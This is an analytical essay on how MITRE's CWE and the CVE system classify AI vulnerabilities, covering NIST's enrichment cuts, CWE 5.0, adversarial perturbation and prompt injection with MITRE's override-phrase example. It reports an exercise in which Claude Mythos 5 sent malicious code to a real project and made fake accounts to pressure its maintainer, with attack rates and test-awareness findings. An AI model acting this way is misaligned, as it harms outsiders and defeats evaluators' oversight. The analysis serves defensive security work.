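Analysts can use CWE-1434 as a label, unlike CWE-1426, but MITRE had no clear examples from CVE records when it published the entry. MITRE suspects that reports describe the damage instead of the setting that contributed to it, or that outside researchers can't see the configuration. Both explanations are plausible, but for now the case for the entry rests on a constructed example.

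### NIST's cut and the quality of the labels

Any attempt to count the causes of AI vulnerabilities depends on these labels, and NIST has begun to check fewer records. It previously aimed to analyse every CVE record and add details, which it calls "enrichment". NIST (2026) announced that from 15 April it would prioritise records that meet certain criteria and still list the rest, but as "lowest priority", with no immediate enrichment. One criterion is that the vulnerability appears in a federal catalogue of those that attackers have exploited (The Record, 2026).

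The reason is the volume of submissions, which rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025 and was almost a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, and still fell behind. It moved its backlog of records from before March 2026 to a "Not Scheduled" category. Users can ask for a particular record by email.

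NIST's announcement mentions severity scores and lists of affected products, but not CWE labels. Labeling will probably get worse too, because NIST adds the labels in the same analysis, as it did for ChuanhuChatGPT. A record that NIST doesn't analyze has only the label, if any, that its publisher or another contributor supplies.

NIST has sometimes chosen a more useful label for a vulnerability than the organisation that first labelled it. *CWE Statistics for Python Software Foundation as of 05/19/2026* (NIST, 2026) compares the foundation's labels with NIST's. For CVE-2024-7592, the foundation had chosen CWE-400, which covers uncontrolled use of resources in general and describes little more than the symptom. NIST chose CWE-1333, which identifies the cause as an inefficient search pattern, something a programmer can look for in code.

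Flaws in small AI tools may be especially likely to miss out. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation for any of the three CWE-1426 records, so they would not qualify as exploited flaws. A wrong label, like the one on the record about Mattermost's permissions, could then go uncorrected. Researchers who compare AI vulnerabilities from before and after April 2026 should also check who assigned the labels, since a shift towards vaguer classes might come from the change at NIST and not from the software.

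NIST regards the new arrangement as only a partial solution. It is developing automated systems for the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), and in August 2026 it asked the public how to modernise the database for an era of AI-powered vulnerability research (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*).

### What CWE 5.0 changes for AI

CWE 5.0 mainly changes the format of entries. The most direct change for AI is that MITRE can now use special lifecycle phases for AI and hardware, whose development does not always follow the usual stages of software development. With these phases, MITRE can record in an entry when a mistake enters a product, when testers can detect it and when developers can prevent it. MITRE's (2026) draft of the new format gave "Prompting" as an example of an AI phase.

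In CWE 5.0, one of CWE-1434's mitigations, a careful process for tuning parameters, is assigned to the phase "Fine-tuning (AI)". This is a poor fit, because fine-tuning means training a finished model further, and changing a model's temperature doesn't require that. The entry's note about mistakes during model training is still under "Build and Compilation", a phase meant for conventional software. The entry is also still in both AI groupings, so the odd overlap in the April view remains.

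Two other changes could help with the problems in CWE-1426. First, entries can now state their dimensions. In the draft, for instance, a test version of "Improper Access Control" has "Access Control" as its type of behaviour and "Improper" as the property of that behaviour. Second, MITRE can record the dimensions on which two related entries differ. For CWE-1426, that would mean stating what makes it more specific than the pillar above it.

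The other change is a new relation called "Overlaps", for the uncommon case in which entries partly cover the same weaknesses. CWE-1426 and CWE-116 look like good candidates, since an analyst could defend either label for ChuanhuChatGPT. Recording the overlap would at least warn people who count labels that the same mistake may appear under two CWE numbers.

CWE 5.0 also adds 16 weaknesses. One of them, CWE-1461, concerns hardware designs that behave differently in simulation than in the finished circuit. Nine new groupings support a guide to secure programming in Python. AI developers use Python heavily, but the guide is for all Python programmers.

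Many users will not see the new structure immediately. It can break tools that read CWE's data, so MITRE released version 4.21 at the same time in the old format, where some of the new information appears only as notes or in reduced form. MITRE is also starting a Cross-Domain Special Interest Group to improve how CWE defines and labels weaknesses across software, hardware and AI.

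## Whether flaws in learned behaviour can be catalogued as weaknesses

Training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that determine how an AI model behaves, so there may be no faulty line of code to find when the model misbehaves. A class of such failures would still be useful if it met four conditions that ordinary CWE classes usually meet: analysts can locate the cause, the behaviour breaks some policy, testers can detect the weakness, and developers have a fix that removes it.

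Command injection meets all four criteria. Code analysis often finds the line that causes it, visitors clearly should not be able to run commands on the server, and passing the arguments separately from the command removes the problem. Flaws in learned behaviour are harder to fit into this scheme, though some fit better than others.

### Adversarial perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, often small, that makes a model misclassify it. MITRE added an entry for such perturbations, *CWE-1039*, in March 2018, two years before it extended the catalogue to hardware. The entry covers products that use machine learning or a similar method to recognise complex inputs, such as images or audio, but do not properly detect or handle inputs altered to cause a wrong result.

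MITRE revised most of the entry in April 2025, including the description, the consequences and the advice on detection and mitigation. The title used to begin with "Automated Recognition Mechanism" and now begins with "Inadequate Detection or Handling", which puts the mistake first, as most CWE titles do.

The mistake itself is still vague. According to the entry, the training data may have been inadequate, or the developers may have tested the model too little or failed to check inputs before passing them to it. MITRE also attributes the weakness to "choices made during optimization". An analyst looking for the first error would struggle to choose among these. MITRE is also unsure where the entry belongs. It currently sits directly under two pillars, "Protection Mechanism Failure" and "Incorrect Comparison", and a note suggests it might fit better beside incorrect type conversion.

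MITRE suggests detecting the weakness by watching for sudden drops in accuracy, checking whether inputs resemble the training data, and comparing the outputs of several models. The first two methods are better at revealing an attack in progress than at showing in advance whether a model is susceptible.

The entry lists seven mitigations, such as adding altered examples to the training data and passing uncertain cases to a person, but it doesn't rate how well they work. Researchers have disagreed about how effective such defences are. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) notes that techniques as simple as JPEG compression can defeat adversarial examples. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) stated that every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences. Both can be true, since an attacker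 who expects compression can try to design an image that survives it.

The policy is also unclear for many classifiers, because people expect them to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, for which a report of one missed email is of little use but a repeatable way to get past the filter deserves attention. Spring and colleagues suggest treating an acceptable error rate as the policy. An attacker would then violate it by sending many inputs that are normally rare.

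Few analysts have used the CWE-1039 label. cve.yack.one's *CWE-1039*, a page of a vulnerability index, has three CVE records. One concerns a product called Aidex, in which a logged-in attacker could list other users' credentials and alter accounts. OffSeq's *CVE-2025-26644* describes a flaw that fits the label better. An attacker at the computer could impersonate someone to the Windows biometric login. The policy in that case is clear, because the login should admit only the account's owner.

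### Giving the flaw an identifier

Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute asked in 2020 what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers. The institute is home to CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities. The researchers' main example was a 2020 note, VU#425163, in which CERT/CC warned that attackers can cause arbitrary misclassifications in classifiers trained by gradient descent. This method, which developers use to train most neural networks, repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors.

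The thought experiment depends on where a flaw lies. Spring and colleagues distinguish four levels:

| Level | Where the flaw lies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The way someone set up one installation | A system folder that any user can change |
| Implementation | A product's code | A buffer overflow in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library |
| Protocol | Rules that many products follow to communicate | A flaw in TLS, which encrypts web traffic |
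| Algorithm | The underlying mathematical method | A flaw in MD5, which computes a short "fingerprint" of a file |

CVE already handles the TensorFlow flaw. The gradient-descent flaw is at the algorithm level, where CVE has few precedents. The closest is MD5, an algorithm that can produce the same fingerprint for two different files. That flaw is listed as CVE-2004-2761, and products that rely on MD5 inherit it.

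A standards body publishes the MD5 specification and can act as its owner, but nobody owns gradient descent. Developers could also replace MD5 with a stronger method, while Spring and colleagues knew of no secure way to train a model by gradient descent.

Under the CVE rules of the time, the lack of a secure alternative favoured assigning a single identifier to the algorithm. Even so, several of the authors and CERT/CC's analysts thought the flaw might belong in CWE. Many organisations require staff to promptly fix every vulnerability that has a CVE identifier, which would be impossible here. The severity score would also be 10, the maximum, because the worst case includes crashing a car, even though some models never receive input from an attacker.

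Moving the flaw to CWE would spare those organisations an impossible deadline, but it would not provide a fix. CWE-1039 already covers the flaw in general terms, and there are no entries beneath it that are more specific.

Spring and colleagues then considered giving identifiers to trained models. Their example was a T-shirt pattern that stops two image-recognition models from detecting the person wearing it. A trained model has a version and can stay in use for years, so it is more like a product than an algorithm is. The advice can also be more specific, such as switching to infrared cameras, for which a deceptive pattern is harder to make. The drawback is that every released model would have a CVE record for an unfixed flaw, which might discourage researchers from sharing their models. Spring and colleagues made no firm recommendation for either algorithms or models, but they thought identifiers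 could get machine-learning researchers and security staff talking to each other.

One possible precedent is CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in Apple's Face ID login that Apple fixed by improving the machine-learning models. Changing what a model has learned can therefore count as a fix, though Apple gave no details showing how complete this one was.

Spring and colleagues also considered eleven deliberate attacks on machine learning listed by a project that Microsoft and Harvard led. They saw these as candidates for CWE entries. CWE-1039 covered one, and at least ten entries still had to be written. By April 2026 MITRE had added only three entries specific to AI, and none was dedicated to poisoned training data or stolen models. This slow progress is understandable, since the name of an attack doesn't identify the mistake that made the attack possible.

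### Prompt injection

MITRE published CWE-1427, its entry for prompt injection, in November 2024, after Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted it. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* reproduces the entry. The weakness is building a prompt from outside data in a way that makes the language model fail to distinguish the user's input from the developer's instructions. MITRE made the entry a child of CWE-77, command injection, the label it had earlier recommended for most such attacks.

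In MITRE's first example, a program asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE entries, using whatever the user types as the entries' IDs. An attacker types "CWE-78" and then tells the chatbot to ignore its instructions and write a pirate poem about parrots. The chatbot adds the poem to its answer. The developer can fix this by accepting only "CWE-" followed by digits, which leaves no room for an instruction.

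Most chatbots have to accept ordinary sentences, so they can't use this fix. In MITRE's second example, an agent has a secret token in its instructions and reveals it when a user asks. MITRE first tells the agent to refuse such requests, but acknowledges that this is not guaranteed to work. The entry also gives a better solution, which is to keep the secret out of the instructions.

The strongest criticism of comparing prompt injection with ordinary injection comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In December 2025, David C, its technical director for platforms research, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous. Database developers can use parameterised queries, which send the user's input separately from the command, so the engine never treats the input as an instruction. A language model receives everything as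 one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts the next one. Developers can train it to prioritise some text, or mark other text as data, but the model has no firm boundary between instructions and data.

David C describes a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs, and an applicant who hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it. David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using its privileges on the attacker's behalf. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so developers should use conventional code to limit what it can do. For example, a model reading a stranger's email should have no more privileges than the stranger.

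The comparison with SQL injection still works in some respects. The developer joins trusted and untrusted text, and a reviewer can find where in the code this happens. The policy is often clear too. For example, applicants should not be able to approve their own CVs. Testers can try known attacks, though passing is weaker evidence of security than it is for ordinary software. Because the model's answers vary, MITRE recommends repeating each test several times. It also recommends testing again whenever the model changes.

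The comparison fails mainly in how the weakness is fixed. MITRE rates cleaning the user's input as highly effective, which seems right when the input should be a CWE number but much too optimistic for free text. David C points out that attackers can rephrase an instruction in endless ways to get past a filter. Restricting what happens after the model responds is more reliable. In CVE-2024-5565, for example, prompt injection let an attacker run Python code through a charting library. MITRE describes this as a chain from prompt injection (CWE-1427) to code injection (CWE-94), and a developer could break the chain by preventing the code injection.

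David C's argument is therefore a better objection to the expected remedy than to having a class at all. CWE has an entry for "confused deputy", CWE-441, and the article links to it.

The boundaries of the class need more work. CWE-1427's mapping notes warn that "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a chatbot to bypass its safety rules) and instructions from untrustworthy third parties may have other root causes. But CWE-1039 describes jailbreaks as "better known as prompt injection attacks". An analyst would have trouble choosing a label for a jailbreak, or even for the doctored CV.

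### Harmful conduct without an attacker

Perturbations and injected prompts both come from someone who wants the model to fail. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 caused trouble without any such attacker, during a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Agents in the exercise had to find protected data in a simulated network. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

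The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the filters that usually block dangerous cyber activity. It had neither told the model to deceive anyone nor explicitly forbidden it. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

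The best CWE label for this incident is probably CWE-250, unnecessary privileges, because the agents needed the internet to download tools but could also use it to contact strangers. AISI has responded with tighter network controls, which should help whichever model it tests next. CWE-1426, unchecked output, might also apply, because AISI had no monitoring designed to stop harmful actions during the exercise. Both labels are illustrative and not official classifications.

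Neither label explains why Mythos 5 used its access this way. AISI's technical analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
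| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |

The same scenarios produced very different rates, so much of the difference must come from the models. Their reasons for holding back also differed. Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account, while Opus 5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task.

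Missing information doesn't explain the conduct well either. In another experiment, the researchers resumed the original task in a simulation from just before the attack. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it still attacked in every sample with 16 edits. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 samples.

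The policy test is fairly easy to apply here. CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability includes violations of an implicit security policy. An exercise on a simulated network does not implicitly allow attacks on strangers, and the last experiment explicitly banned such attacks.

The cause is much less certain. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured completing tasks, but they lacked details of the training and call their evidence indirect. They also found signs of "motivated reasoning". For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for a coding assistant, although a human using such an assistant could have the same file. This helps explain how the model justified the attack, but not what a developer should change in training.

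A model may recognise that it is being tested, a problem that seldom arises with ordinary code. In just 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test. Newer Anthropic models considered this much more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether those models attacked less because they were better aligned or because they recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% result may not predict what it would do on the real internet.

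For the same reason, nobody can yet say that retraining has removed the problem. But the behaviour recurred, which is one of the main reasons to create a class. Six of the eight models, from two companies, attempted at least one delivery. An entry for agents that harm outsiders while pursuing a task would therefore describe a real behaviour, even if the underlying mistake is unknown.

### Is insecure behaviour enough?

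MITRE's approach allows for an entry on a flaw in learned behaviour. In a research note in its AI view, MITRE says that CWE describes most weaknesses as potentially insecure behaviour, whether that behaviour comes from design, code, configuration or data. By this reasoning, it matters less that Mythos 5's conduct came from training.

The view also cites two works by Jonathan Spring, the lead author of the 2020 thought experiment, who has since moved to the US cybersecurity agency CISA. One is a 2023 article with Christine Lai, "Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception", and the other is a 2026 conference talk, "AI Systems Are Software Systems". Treating AI systems as software, as both titles do, gives developers no excuse to wait for a new theory of AI before restricting an agent's privileges or checking its output. It is less helpful when the remaining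 problem is in the model.

MITRE acknowledges in the same note that common attacks on AI are still difficult to distinguish from the weaknesses behind them, and that much of the latest research has focused on the attacks. Describing behaviour may be enough for a broad class, but a base weakness also has to suggest specific methods of detection and prevention. An entry based on the Mythos 5 incident could suggest such methods for the agent's permissions, but could hardly do so for its training.

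Cattell and colleagues think AI needs its own process for reporting problems. They define a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside a model's defined intent and scope. Like AVID's definition, this includes failures without an attacker. Developers would publish the intent and scope in advance, and an independent panel would settle disputes. This is a sensible answer to the policy problem because the published intent and scope give testers something to compare a model's behaviour with.

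Cattell and colleagues have good reasons for wanting a separate process for reporting AI flaws. A model often has no clear line between a normal and an exploited state, so a valid report may need statistics from many cases. Companies also change hosted models without users noticing, after which nobody outside the company can reproduce the problem. But these are mainly objections to handling AI flaws as CVE handles software vulnerabilities, not to classifying them. They cite CWE's history as evidence that a shared taxonomy for machine learning is achievable.

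In practice, flaws in models have been treated unevenly. Cattell and colleagues note that a flaw in Proofpoint's email filter, which could let an attacker build a copy of the model, received a CVE identifier. A way to fool Cylance's malware detector received a CERT/CC note but no identifier. In February 2025 the CVE Program published guidance on identifiers for AI-related vulnerabilities, which could make such decisions more consistent.

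The general CVE rules that Spring and colleagues examined in 2020 required the organisation assigning identifiers to accept an owner's judgement that something was a vulnerability in its product. Under those rules, Anthropic could have declared the conduct of Mythos 5 a vulnerability. However, the rules excluded products that were neither licensable nor publicly available, and AISI had tested the model in a configuration that was not on sale.
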